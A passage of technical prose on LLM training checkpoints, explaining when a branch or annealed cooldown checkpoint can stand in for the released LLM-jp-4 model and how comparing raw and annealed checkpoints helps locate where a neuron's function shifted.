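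A branch is a good stand-in for the released model only if it starts near the end of the run and uses the release data. The last LLM-jp-4 branch is a special case because the released model was trained from it, but that training included another 4.2 trillion tokens of pretraining and then two further stages. A branch from a tenth of the way through a run has low noise and perhaps high curvature, like the released model, but it lacks most of what that model learned.

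The raw checkpoint is better for studying what the model was doing at step t of the main run, because the main run never passed through any of the annealed models. The annealed models from 100 and 110 billion tokens came from separate cooldowns, each starting from its own raw checkpoint, so the second didn't develop from the first. If a function is in one neuron in the first annealed model and a different neuron in the second, it may have moved during the main run or during either cooldown. Comparing the two raw checkpoints and the two annealed models can help show where the move happened.
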